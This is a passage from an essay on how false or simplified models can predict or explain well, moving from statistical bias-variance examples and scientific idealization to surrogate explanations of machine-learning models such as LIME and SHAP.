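In all these cases the true explanation would have predicted at least as well as the false one, but in statistics a false model can predict better than the true one. Shmueli divides a model's expected squared error on a new case into three parts: noise, which no model can remove; *bias*, the error from giving the model the wrong form; and *estimation variance*, the error from working out the model's numbers from a limited sample. Someone who wants the truth will try to remove bias, while someone who wants good forecasts will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

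Suppose that the yield of a tomato crop depends on sunshine and on warmth:

yield = a × sunshine + b × warmth + noise

The grower has data on n past harvests. She records each quantity as its difference from the average, and rescales sunshine and warmth so that the average square of each is 1. The correlation between sunshine and warmth is r, and the noise has variance s². She can fit the true model, which has both factors, or a false one in which only sunshine matters. She fits either one by least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on past harvests. She then compares the models on an imagined new set of harvests with the same sunshine and warmth as before but fresh noise.

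Sunny seasons are usually warm, so part of the warmth is predictable from the sunshine. Call the rest e, so that warmth = r × sunshine + e. In the records, e is uncorrelated with sunshine, and its average square is 1 − r². Substituting this into the first equation gives:

yield = (a + br) × sunshine + b × e + noise

Since sunshine and e are uncorrelated, least squares gives the same estimate of (a + br) whether or not the model includes e. Any error in that estimate therefore affects both models equally, and they differ only in how they treat b × e.

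The false model leaves it out. It misses b × e on every harvest, which adds b²(1 − r²) to its average squared error.

The true model includes warmth, so we have to estimate its effect, b. The variance of that estimate is s² / (n(1 − r²)), which is large when the data are noisy, the harvests are few, or warmth stays close to what sunshine predicts. An error in b affects the forecast only through e, the part of warmth that sunshine doesn't predict, so we multiply the variance by the average square of e, which is 1 − r². The two factors of 1 − r² cancel, so estimating b adds s²/n to the average squared error of the forecasts. When sunshine and warmth are highly correlated, b is hard to estimate precisely, but an error in it has little effect on the forecasts.

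So the false model predicts better, on average, whenever

s²/n > b²(1 − r²), or equivalently n < s² / (b²(1 − r²)).

With b = 0.2, r = 0.9 and s = 1, leaving warmth out adds 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076 to the prediction error, so the false model predicts better with fewer than about 132 harvests.

| Past harvests | Expected squared error, sunshine only (false) | Expected squared error, sunshine and warmth (true) |
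|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.058 | 1.100 |
| 50 | 1.028 | 1.040 |
| 132 | 1.015 | 1.015 |
| 1,000 | 1.009 | 1.002 |

More data reverses the result because the error from estimating b shrinks as records accumulate, while the error from ignoring warmth stays at 0.0076. The number of harvests needed depends heavily on the correlation between sunshine and warmth. If they were uncorrelated, the true model would predict better after only 25 harvests. With a correlation of 0.99, it would need more than 1,250.

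The false model's advantage is small here, about 1% at 50 harvests, because most of the error is noise. The advantage grows when there are many minor factors to leave out. If ten factors each behaved like warmth and were otherwise unrelated to one another, dropping all of them at 50 harvests would cut the expected error from 1.22 to about 1.10. Shmueli cites a result by Wu, Harris and McAuley that extends the inequality above to any number of omitted predictors. She concludes that a model with missing predictors can forecast better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the predictors are highly correlated, or the sample is small.

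The sunshine model is false as well as incomplete, because it gives the wrong number for the effect of sunshine. If the true effect, a, is 0.5, the model will put it at about 0.68 (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), because its estimate for sunshine includes most of the effect of warmth. A grower who installs lamps that give light without heat will get less from them than the model predicts. If she heats the greenhouse on dull days, the model will predict no improvement. The calculation assumed that future harvests would have the same mixture of sunshine and warmth as past ones, and both changes break that assumption.

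The grower doesn't know b, so she can't calculate the crossing point for herself. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, describe a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that lets her estimate from the data which model will predict better. The method starts from each model's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data, and subtracts one for every adjustable number in the model. Adding warmth therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worthwhile. If the noise variance is known, it will raise it on average by

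½ + n b²(1 − r²) / (2s²).

The ½ is there because an extra coefficient always fits some of the noise, even if warmth has no effect. The expression exceeds 1 exactly when n b²(1 − r²) exceeds s², which again happens at about 132 harvests. The method may choose wrongly for any one set of records, but on average it favours the model that will forecast better.

Forster and Sober use this result to help explain why scientists value simplicity. Philosophers had traditionally held that the data can't determine the form of a curve, so that prior probabilities, simplicity or background theory must decide. On Akaike's approach, simplicity matters because needless complexity tends to make predictions worse. This gives the grower a good reason to use the simple model when she has 50 harvests, but no reason to believe that warmth has no effect. Shmueli makes the same point by quoting the marketing researchers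 Hagerty and Srinivasan, who warned that higher predictive validity does not make a model "truer".

The grower can get better evidence of whether a model is true by measuring the effect of light in more than one way and checking whether the results agree. The sunshine model would give her 0.68 from the greenhouse records but 0.5 from a trial with cool lamps, which should make her suspicious. With enough records, the true model would give about 0.5 both times. Newton's law of gravitation gained this kind of support because the motions of different planets and moons gave agreeing measurements of how gravity weakens with distance.

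### Rules that people can apply

People make mistakes when they apply rules, so a simple false rule may serve them better than a complicated true one, even when nobody has to estimate anything. Suppose a courier company prices parcels by weight, size, distance, delivery day and fragility. A new clerk has the full rules and gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time. If any mistake leads to a wrong price, he will price about 77% of parcels correctly (0.95 to the fifth power).

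A colleague then tells him that the price depends only on weight. This is false, but most customers send small, sturdy boxes to nearby addresses, so pricing by weight alone gives the official price for 90% of parcels. If the clerk reads the scales correctly 99% of the time, he will price about 89% of parcels correctly. A computerised till that made no mistakes would price every parcel correctly with the full rules, but only 90% with the false one. If the clerk practised until he got each step right about 98% of the time, he would price more parcels correctly with the full rules than with the shortcut.

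Like the grower, the clerk has a true account and loses accuracy in using it. The grower's problem is a shortage of data, but a thousand more examples of correctly priced parcels would help the clerk only if they made him more careful or more skilled.

### True explanations that do not help

Researchers often assume that a good causal explanation will predict well. Shmueli found examples in ecology, economics, epidemiology and information systems where people inferred a model's predictive power from how well it fitted the data used to build it. She and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006. Only 52 were empirical papers with predictive claims, and only seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing.

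The most obvious obstacle is that the recipient may be unable to read the explanation, as with the printout of ResNet's parameters. Even with a much smaller network of a million weights, someone who took ten seconds to multiply each weight by its input and add the result to a running total would need nearly a year of eight-hour days to work out one prediction.

A model's length alone doesn't determine whether a person can use it. Sokol and Vogt, in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, compare neural networks with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. A balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with 1,024 endings is far too big to take in at once, but each case passes through only ten questions, and the reader can ignore the other branches. A neural network processes its inputs all together, so a reader can't skip most of it in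 the same way. Even a formula with only four terms will be unreadable if each term stands for a quantity that another program computed and that has no everyday meaning.

People also misread explanations that look easy. Sokol and Vogt cite a finding by Bell and colleagues (2022) that people shown a diagram of a decision tree tend to think the feature in the first question is the most important, though it may not be. Suppose a tree accurately describes a cinema's pricing. Its first question is whether the film starts before noon, which takes 50 pence off the ticket, and its second is the customer's age, which can halve the price. A reader who concluded that the time of day mattered most would advise a pensioner to come in the morning and might not mention the pensioner discount.

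Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. They call a model transparent if someone can inspect how it works, and a description taken directly from such a model will also be transparent in the sense of being true. They argue that a person or an algorithm still has to reason from the description to whatever the recipient wants to know, and that this reasoning depends on context, including the recipient's technical skill and knowledge of the subject. Sometimes the reasoning is routine, such as following a decision tree's branches, and sometimes it takes outside knowledge and some ingenuity.

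Transparency is necessary for comprehension but not for prediction. The courier's clerk doesn't understand how the company sets its prices, yet he predicts most of them. The other half of the argument suggests having an algorithm do some of the reasoning as a remedy. A program can extract a few short rules from an enormous tree, and rules taken directly from the tree will be true of it, though they won't cover all of it.

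Sometimes the recipient understands the explanation but lacks a fact she needs to apply it. A borrower who is told "Your mortgage rate is two points above the central bank's rate" can't work out her own rate if she doesn't know the central bank's. This is usually the easiest failure to fix, because she needs only one number, unless that number doesn't exist yet. "It sold for so much because 30 people were bidding" may be a good explanation of an auction price, but, as Shmueli notes, someone who has to forecast the price before the auction opens can't use the number of bidders. Once the auction is under way, she can use the number so far.

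Other explanations work only in hindsight, however much the recipient knows at the time. The classic example is paresis, a form of late syphilis, which Scriven discussed in a 1959 article. If a patient has paresis, the explanation is that he went through the earlier stages of syphilis without penicillin. But according to Salmon, only about 25% of untreated patients develop paresis. A doctor predicting whether each of 100 people with untreated latent syphilis would develop it would therefore be right most often if she said "no paresis" every time. She would be right in about 75 cases and miss the other 25 or so, even though the untreated syphilis would later explain them.

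The explanation has some predictive use. It lets her rule out paresis in anyone who has never had syphilis, and it raises the probability for a patient with untreated syphilis from zero to about one in four. It also gives her a reason to prescribe penicillin. But she can't use it to identify the 25 patients who will develop paresis.

A defender of Hempel could answer that untreated syphilis is only part of the explanation. On this view, something else must distinguish the 25 patients with paresis from the other 75, and once doctors found it they would have an explanation that also predicts. That may be right about paresis, but for events that happen partly by chance, such as the decay of a particular atom, there may be no further factor to find. Whether untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis also depends on whom he is compared with. It explains why he has paresis when his healthy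 brother doesn't, but not why he has it when another untreated patient doesn't.

Salmon thought Scriven's example refutes the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction, but only if that claim includes statistical explanations. When the laws and circumstances guarantee an outcome, someone who knew them early enough could have deduced it. Scriven also argued that evolutionary biology explains which species have evolved without predicting which will. Salmon gave the same reply because he regarded evolutionary theory as statistical.

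Finally, a true explanation may leave out a factor that matters in other cases. An insurer might tell a driver, "Your premium would have been £80 lower if you had kept your car in a garage." This may be true for her, but her neighbour, who has two speeding convictions, might save nothing by renting a garage because his record already puts him in the highest price band. Such explanations are popular because they are brief and suggest something to do. Sokol and Vogt observe that they can be truthful about a model's behaviour without generalising, since each one concerns a single person and assumes that everything else stays the same. To predict his own premium, the neighbour would need either many more such statements or the factor that this one omitted.

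Recipients have more trouble noticing a factor that an explanation omits than a fact they need to look up. The borrower knows that she needs the central bank's rate, but the neighbour can't learn from the insurer's sentence that convictions matter, so he will probably make a confident but wrong prediction. An insurer that wanted to mislead him could do so by choosing which true statements to make.

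### What people do with a model's workings

Several of these mechanisms appeared together when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. They ran four experiments using their two models of apartment prices, with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, they randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Two groups used the two-feature model and two used the eight-feature model. In each pair, one group saw the model's coefficients and the other saw only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment.

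The participants practised on ten apartments, where they saw the actual selling prices and, if they had a model, its predictions. Then they went through 12 new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten were typical. The last two had one bedroom each but two or three bathrooms, and the models overpriced them because each bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction regardless of the number of bedrooms.

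People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst, worse even than people who saw only predictions, although the coefficients they saw were a complete and true account of how the model calculated prices. The two models gave identical rounded outputs on the typical apartments, so the difference can't have come from one model's outputs being harder to guess. The result suggests that people who had the eight-feature model would have predicted it better from the two-feature description, which is false of that model, though the researchers didn't test this.

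Being able to guess the model's predictions didn't lead people to make better use of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. On the typical apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

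More surprisingly, when pricing an odd apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who couldn't. They also gave worse estimates than that group for the odd apartment with two bathrooms, a real one with a known price. People with no model estimated that apartment's price better than people who had one. The results were much the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants, which used prices a tenth as high to match the rest of the country.

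One possible reason is that people who couldn't see the model's workings wrongly assumed it would allow for the strange layout. They therefore guessed it would predict a lower price than it did, and may have stuck close to that guess when they estimated the price themselves. If so, a false belief about the model helped them get the apartment's price right. Another possibility is that people who could see the workings paid so much attention to the coefficients that they failed to notice the extra bathrooms.

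The later experiments favour the second possibility but don't rule out the first. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they learned there would be a model. Those who later saw its workings were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, nobody had to guess the model's predictions, so there was no earlier guess to stick to. People who saw the workings still stayed closer to the inflated predictions. One apartment in this experiment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, so the model added $1,050,000 for bathrooms and only $350,000 for floor area. When the researchers told people in a red message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, the difference between those who could see the workings and those who couldn't was no longer significant.

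These experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were laypeople who spent a short time on it for a dollar or two. The finding that the visible eight-feature model came last was from an unplanned analysis, although it appeared in both of the first two experiments. Experts who used the same model every day might well learn to handle eight coefficients. Visible workings can expose errors, as they did for the researchers, who saw that the model overvalued additional bathrooms and so knew which apartments would make it fail. The researchers had time and reason to look for mistakes, while the participants were busy estimating prices.

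### Reasoning that resists words

In all these cases somebody could write down the true explanation, but for some skilled judgements, the person or program making them may have no true explanation short enough to use. The go program AlphaGo combined a search through possible sequences of moves with neural networks that judged how promising a position was. A strong player could follow the sequences if the program printed them. But the networks' judgements came from weights adjusted over an enormous number of games, and nobody could summarise those weights in a few sentences. A programmer could have the program print a few sequences that turned out the way the networks had judged. These might persuade a human player, but they would be chosen afterwards to illustrate the judgement and would not be the reason for it.

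Human experts, too, often make good predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose an experienced nurse warns a doctor that a patient is about to get worse and, when asked why, says that his colour is poor. She may believe this, but her warning came from a general impression, built up over thousands of patients, that she can't break down into separate signs. The doctor examines the patient, finds his colour normal and dismisses the warning. If her warnings are right six times in ten, and poor colour by itself is right only twice in ten, he has rejected strong evidence because a weaker sign was absent. If the nurse is just as worried after learning that the patient's colour is normal, that suggests colour was not the real reason for her warning.

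Demanding a reason for everything can therefore do harm. It encourages people to give reasons that didn't influence them, and it may lead them to make decisions that are easy to defend rather than good. A go master, for example, would play worse if he played only moves he could fully justify.

The nurse could instead describe the impression truthfully: "I can't say what it is, but I've looked after hundreds of patients like him, and when I've felt this way before I've been right more often than not." This is true if she has kept an accurate count, and it gives the doctor a reasonable idea of how much weight to put on the warning. It is most useful in work where people soon find out whether they were right. A judge who keeps a prisoner locked up because he feels the man is dangerous will never learn whether the feeling was correct. The doctor also couldn't tell from the nurse's record whether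 she was responding to the patient's breathing or to being reminded of someone who had died, so he would still have to work out what to treat.

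## How much falsehood can a good explanation contain?

Heating a sealed steel bottle of nitrogen raises the pressure inside. Physicists usually explain this by treating the nitrogen as an *ideal gas*, whose molecules have no size and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false of real nitrogen, so the explanation relies on an idealization.

The ideal gas law starts from true claims. A gas is a vast number of moving molecules, and it presses on its container because they keep hitting the walls. Its temperature, measured from absolute zero, is proportional to the average of their squared speeds. If every molecule moves twice as fast, it hits the walls twice as hard and twice as often, so the pressure quadruples, and so does the temperature. The full law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant.

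The falsehoods come in when physicists turn this reasoning into an exact law. If molecules have no size, each one can move through the whole volume of the bottle. If they don't attract one another, no molecule slows down before it reaches the wall because its neighbours are pulling it back. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected both claims in 1873:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

Here b stands for the volume the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a stands for the strength of their attraction, which lowers it. The table applies his equation to 28 grams of nitrogen (one mole) at 27°C, with textbook values for a and b. Pressures are in bars, and one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure.

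| Volume of the bottle | Ideal gas law | Correction for size | Correction for attraction | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 litres | 1.0000 | +0.0016 | −0.0022 | 0.9994 |
| 0.131 litres | 190 | +80 | −80 | 190 |
| 0.07 litres | 356 | +441 | −280 | 517 |

In the largest bottle the false claims hardly matter, and in the smallest they make the predicted pressure about 30% too low. In the middle bottle both claims are badly wrong, but the ideal gas law still gives the right pressure at 27°C because the two errors happen to cancel. They no longer cancel at 127°C, which a test at 27°C alone would not reveal. The ideal gas law predicts that heating the bottle from 27°C to 127°C raises the pressure by 63 bars, while van der Waals's equation predicts a rise of 90 bars.

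### Does understanding require truth?

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks that we can accept the ideal gas explanation, read properly, without believing anything false. On his account, an explanation should contain only what made a difference to the outcome. We start with a full description of the causes and remove whatever we can, as long as the outcome still follows from the rest. For the largest bottle, we can remove both the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. A physicist could leave these unmentioned, but setting them to zero is also a way to tell other physicists that they don't matter here.

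In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) illustrates idealization with the map of the London Underground, which shows bending tunnels as straight lines. Passengers who know the convention can take the straight lines to mean that the bends don't matter for changing trains. But tourists who use the map to judge walking distances will go wrong, because it distorts them.

Physicists can check whether the molecules' size and attraction are irrelevant. As Sullivan explains, they can derive a more accurate law, the virial equation, which adds correction terms to the ideal gas law. In the conditions where the ideal law works, these terms are tiny. For nitrogen in the largest bottle, they change the predicted pressure by less than 0.1 per cent.

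Strevens's account has more trouble with idealizations that distort something important. A vampire bat that fails to feed can starve within a few nights, and bats that have fed will often share blood with one that hasn't. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists treat it as a repeated game. If giving a meal shortens the donor's survival time by six hours and extends the hungry bat's by 18, sharing benefits the donor in the long run when it has more than a one-in-three chance of getting a similar meal back. But the model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. In a real colony of 30, one bad winter could kill all the sharers, even if sharing is beneficial on average. The assumption of an infinite population therefore distorts a factor that makes a difference to whether the habit survives.

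Angela Potochnik uses the bats to argue for a more permissive view. The world contains far more causes than any person can follow, so scientists pick one causal pattern and suppress others, including some that matter, to help people understand the one they care about. An idealization is good if it serves such an aim. The pattern itself still has to be real, so the model would explain nothing about bats if they never reciprocated.

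Potochnik's view faces a difficulty because people have different aims, and a simplification that serves the modeller may harm someone else. Sullivan describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. Suppose a road and a farm each release 100 tonnes, and 40 tonnes from each land more than five kilometres away. The model would count 60 tonnes from the road and 100 from the farm, so the farm's share would rise from half to 62.5%. RIVM later removed the simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. Potochnik could fairly reply that the simplification was a bad idealization for deciding whom to blame, but that reply works only if the farmers' aims count as well as those of the people who ran the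 model.

Catherine Elgin values falsehoods more than Strevens does. She calls an idealization "true enough" when its distance from the truth is negligible for the purpose at hand. As Oh and Jin (2026) summarize her view in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, a representation's acceptability depends on the wider argument or theory it belongs to. Elgin thinks some falsehoods contribute to understanding by drawing attention to a feature that the model shares with the real thing and that a full description would obscure. She also points to progress in science. Copernicus was wrong to give the planets circular orbits, but he understood their motions better than people who put the earth at the centre. If only true theories gave understanding, that improvement would be hard to describe.

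The middle bottle of nitrogen is a hard case for "true enough". The ideal gas law is as good as van der Waals's equation for the purpose of predicting the pressure at 27°C, but it is a poor explanation of why the pressure is 190 bars, because it leaves out two large effects that happen to cancel. Elgin can say that the purpose was understanding all along. But nobody could discover that the law was unfit for that purpose by checking this prediction. They would have to test the law at another temperature or compare it with a better theory.

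Kareem Khalifa and several other philosophers hold that an explanation's central claims must be true, although peripheral ones may be false. In a 2019 paper, Khalifa and Sullivan argued that only the true parts of an idealization add understanding, while the false parts add convenience. Someone who used the virial equation would learn at least as much about why pressure rises with temperature as someone who used the ideal gas model, but would have to do longer calculations.

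Newton's theory of gravity is a test case for this view. Gravitational force was central for Newton, but Einstein's general relativity replaces it with the curvature of space and time. Yet students who learn Newton's theory seem to understand why the moon goes around the earth. Khalifa could answer that the theory's central claim was instead that the earth's mass makes the moon accelerate towards it, at a rate that decreases with the square of the distance, which is very nearly true. But we can confidently call this the central claim because we already know which parts of Newton's theory survived. A student in 1750 didn't know that, so they couldn't have used Khalifa's condition to tell how much of the theory to rely on.

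Another option is to deny that idealizations are false. *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, which defends the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, treats idealizations as an exception to the view that scientific statements are true or false. If "the molecules have no size" doesn't represent anything, it can't misrepresent anything. But then it is harder to explain what goes wrong in the smallest bottle, where the obvious answer is that the molecules do have a size and it matters.

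These philosophers disagree less about the gas than their slogans suggest. They can all accept that the molecules' collisions explain its behavior and that ignoring the molecules' size is harmless at everyday pressure. They would disagree about whether a being that could follow every molecule at once would still need the ideal gas model. Khalifa's view implies that it would lose only convenience without the model. Strevens could say that it would still want to know which details made no difference. Potochnik would be less interested in its needs, because she thinks science is for people. But they all hold that an explanation's falsehoods must not spoil the answer to the question someone is asking.

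### Atomic models and thunder gods

Besold and Uckelman (2018) reach a similar position in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* by looking at everyday explanations. If someone asks why a car is red, one could answer that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it red, or that nobody has painted it blue. The first answer would suit a physics lesson, and the last would suit a garage that was supposed to repaint the car. They argue that a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the recipient act in a more informed way. The reason must also at least approximate the truth, though it need not be true.

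Besold and Uckelman turn this into four requirements for AI systems that explain decisions. *Communicative effectiveness* means that users understand the explanation and what follows from it, well enough to adapt how they deal with the system. *Accuracy sufficiency* and *truth sufficiency* mean that the explanation is accurate and truthful enough for the context, though not perfectly so. *Epistemic satisfaction* means that users feel their search for an explanation is over. They consider each requirement necessary and all four together sufficient.

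The last one is risky on its own, because our lender's applicants might well be satisfied with "refused for low income" and have no reason to ask again. Truth sufficiency has to prevent this, so it matters how much truth is sufficient. Besold and Uckelman call this question very important but do not address it.

Besold and Uckelman base their main argument that false explanations can explain on the history of atomic models. Physicists replaced J. J. Thomson's model with Ernest Rutherford's, and Rutherford's with Niels Bohr's, and people commonly say that each had more explanatory power than the last. Besold and Uckelman argue that this comparison would make no sense if the earlier, false models had explained nothing.

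Bohr's model of hydrogen shows that a partly false explanation can still get something right. In 1913 Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and he calculated that the energy of the nth orbit is −13.6/n² electronvolts. An electron that drops from the third orbit to the second should therefore give off 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts, as light. Light of that energy has a wavelength of 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does glow red at that wavelength. Electrons don't travel in circles, but the energy levels are real and the light does carry away the difference between them. So the model correctly explains the wavelength, given the levels. But it used the false orbits to explain why the levels have those energies, and Bohr's method fails for helium, which has only one more electron.

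Thomson was right that atoms contain electrons, Rutherford that they have a tiny, heavy nucleus, and Bohr that their energies come in steps. So someone who requires the central claims to be true can accept the series of models. Also, even a false hypothesis can have a great deal of explanatory power on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, so explanatory power doesn't have to mean success at explaining. The history of the atom is therefore compatible with Besold and Uckelman's view but doesn't establish it.

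They use thunder gods to show that their view doesn't accept every explanation. "Thor is banging his hammer" may satisfy someone who asks about thunder, and it suggests an action, such as a sacrifice to make him stop. They say it is too far from the truth to be a very good explanation. But their third condition makes approximate truth necessary, so by their own account it shouldn't count as an explanation at all. It is also doubtful that the story helps anyone act in a more informed way, since the sacrifice won't stop the thunder.

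A story about Thor is harder to dismiss if it predicts well. Suppose a village believes that he gets angry on hot, humid afternoons and throws his hammer at whatever stands tallest. The villagers will come down from the hills at the right times and keep away from lone trees, but their explanation is no closer to the truth about what causes lightning. "Approximately true" has a clear meaning for the pressure in the largest bottle, where the ideal gas law is off by less than one part in a thousand, but we have no way to measure how far Thor is from an electrical discharge. It is easier to ask which uses of the story are safe. It works for deciding when to leave the hill, but it would give nobody a reason to put up a lightning rod, and it would lead the village to waste goats on sacrifices.

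Besold and Uckelman also support truth sufficiency with the example of a doctor who spares a patient worrying but irrelevant details. The doctor's account is incomplete, but everything in it may be true. Leaving things out needs a different defence from saying false things, because patients can ask for more if they know an account is partial, but don't know that anything needs correcting if they are given a false one.

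### Explanations that "must be wrong"

The same dispute arose in machine learning over surrogate models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". By an explanation she means a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were completely faithful, she argues, it would equal the original, and we wouldn't need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If we can't tell which explanations are wrong, we can't trust any of them, or the black box.

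The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. A true statement about part of a model's behaviour is incomplete, not wrong. A surrogate can also match every output without being the same as the original, as the guard's squaring rule matched the robot that added odd numbers. The argument about the 10% is better. The ideal gas law is also wrong in many cases, but engineers know that it fails at high pressure and low temperature, whereas someone with a 90% surrogate often can't say where it fails.

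Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate may predict well while using the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to estimate who will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the effect of age on the score follows a curve, a straight line will fit it badly, and if the leftover error is correlated with race, it will appear in the linear model as an effect of race.

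Rudin would like people to call surrogate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would easily fix the falsehood. But she mainly recommends avoiding surrogates in high-stakes decisions and using models that people can read directly. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Where such rules exist, there is little reason to accept a false explanation. Rudin hasn't come across a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, though she allows that some may exist.

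In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher replied that much of science would also fail Rudin's standard. The ideal gas law misdescribes how real gases work and sometimes gives the wrong answer, yet it helps people understand gases. He compared the law with LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily.

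Suppose that a bank's program multiplies an applicant's income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by her years in her current job, and accepts anyone who scores at least 7. An applicant with £30,000 and two years scores 6. Near her case, a weighted sum like LIME's would come out close to

score = 2 × income + 3 × years − 6.

The formula is a false description of the program, because the program multiplies income by years in the job and the formula adds a term for each. But for an applicant who earns £31,000 and has been in the job for 2.1 years, the program gives 6.51 and the formula gives 6.5. For someone who earns £90,000 and started today, the program gives 0 and the formula gives 12, so the program would refuse and the formula would accept.

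Fleisher found three benefits of scientific idealization in LIME. It simplifies, since anyone can work out a weighted sum. It shows which features don't matter by setting their weights to zero. And it focuses on the pattern the applicant cares about, which is how small changes would affect her. This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can't explain in principle, but it is less reassuring to an applicant who wants to know whether her own explanation is good. As Sullivan remarks, Fleisher shows that methods such as LIME are meant to idealize in this way, but he doesn't ask whether particular methods succeed.

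### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection to an explanation, but she thinks the comparison with physics has to be justified for each method. Her evaluation has four stages. Researchers should first decide what the explanation is for, then say what kind of idealization they are using and why it suits that purpose. Third, they should turn its ideals into rules that a method can pass or fail, and fourth, check that the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. For the second stage, she borrows Strevens's account, on which an idealization may distort only what makes no difference, and derives three possible rules from it.

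The first rule, which she calls *map*, requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. The lender's income explanation fails because it matches only 900 of the 1,000 decisions. The leading methods also fail. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best one agreed with the black box about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Map is also too easy to satisfy in one respect. It ignores how the outputs are produced, so the guard's explanation of the robot would pass.

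The second rule, *elimination*, requires the black box to reach the same decision when we remove any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The income explanation treats the postcode as irrelevant, but without a postcode the lender's program would have nothing to look up, so the explanation fails even for applicants whose refusals it predicts correctly. "Refused for your postcode" passes, because the program reaches the same decision without the income or the date of birth.

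The middle bottle of nitrogen shows why the words "any combination" are essential. If we ignore both the size of the molecules and their attraction, the pressure still comes out at 190 bars, but if we ignore only their size, it drops to about 110. A test that only removed both at once would have passed an explanation that leaves out two large causes.

Elimination comes closest to checking whether an explanation is true, but it is hard to carry out. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. For a single decision with 20 supposedly irrelevant features, there are more than a million combinations to remove. Most programs also need a value for every feature, so the tester has to replace the ones she removes, and the result may depend on whether she uses zero, an average or a random value. An explanation that treats nothing as irrelevant passes automatically, so elimination has to be combined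 with Strevens's other requirement, that an explanation should name as few difference-makers as possible.

The third rule, *prob*, relaxes either of the other two by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the income explanation passes the relaxed version of map. Sullivan thinks even 0.8 may be too low to show what caused a decision, and that people usually want the actual reason for a decision about them, not the most probable one. She suggests prob could suit engineers looking for faults or bias in a model, since they can then check what they find.

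She finds that LIME fails by these rules, and so does SHAP, another popular method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the features. The evidence is direct on map but less so on elimination. Other researchers had hidden the most important feature from both methods, and had found that such methods can give very different explanations after small changes to the input. This shows that the methods can distort what matters, but not how often they do so when nobody is interfering. Her verdict also depends on Strevens's standard, which she adopts as a working hypothesis.

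The last stage of her evaluation accounts for another difference from physics. The ideal gas law rarely misleads physicists because they know what it idealizes. A loan applicant who sees a bar chart of important features usually doesn't know that it comes from a second model, or that it holds only for cases like hers.

Sullivan applies the same stages to *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what change would have reversed a decision. Defenders say these can't be false, because they come from the black box itself. The bank could tell its applicant, "We would have accepted you if you had earned £35,000," and this is true, since 3.5 × 2 is 7. But if she moves to a job that pays £35,000, her years in the job go back to zero, and so does her score. The statement describes the program accurately but is useless as advice, because it leaves out how income and length of service are connected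 in the world.

Sullivan therefore separates explanations meant to help people understand a model from those meant to help them get a better result. The two aims can conflict. If a program refused someone mainly because of her gender, advice on what to change would have to leave out the main reason. Sullivan accepts such omissions as long as the recipient knows she is getting advice about what to do next, not the reason for the refusal.

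One remedy she considers is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. An attack designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, so disagreement between them could reveal a problem. But combining conflicting explanations would require a rule, and averaging won't help if one explanation cites income and another cites postcode. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give entirely conflicting explanations of the same system.

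### True of the model, false of the world

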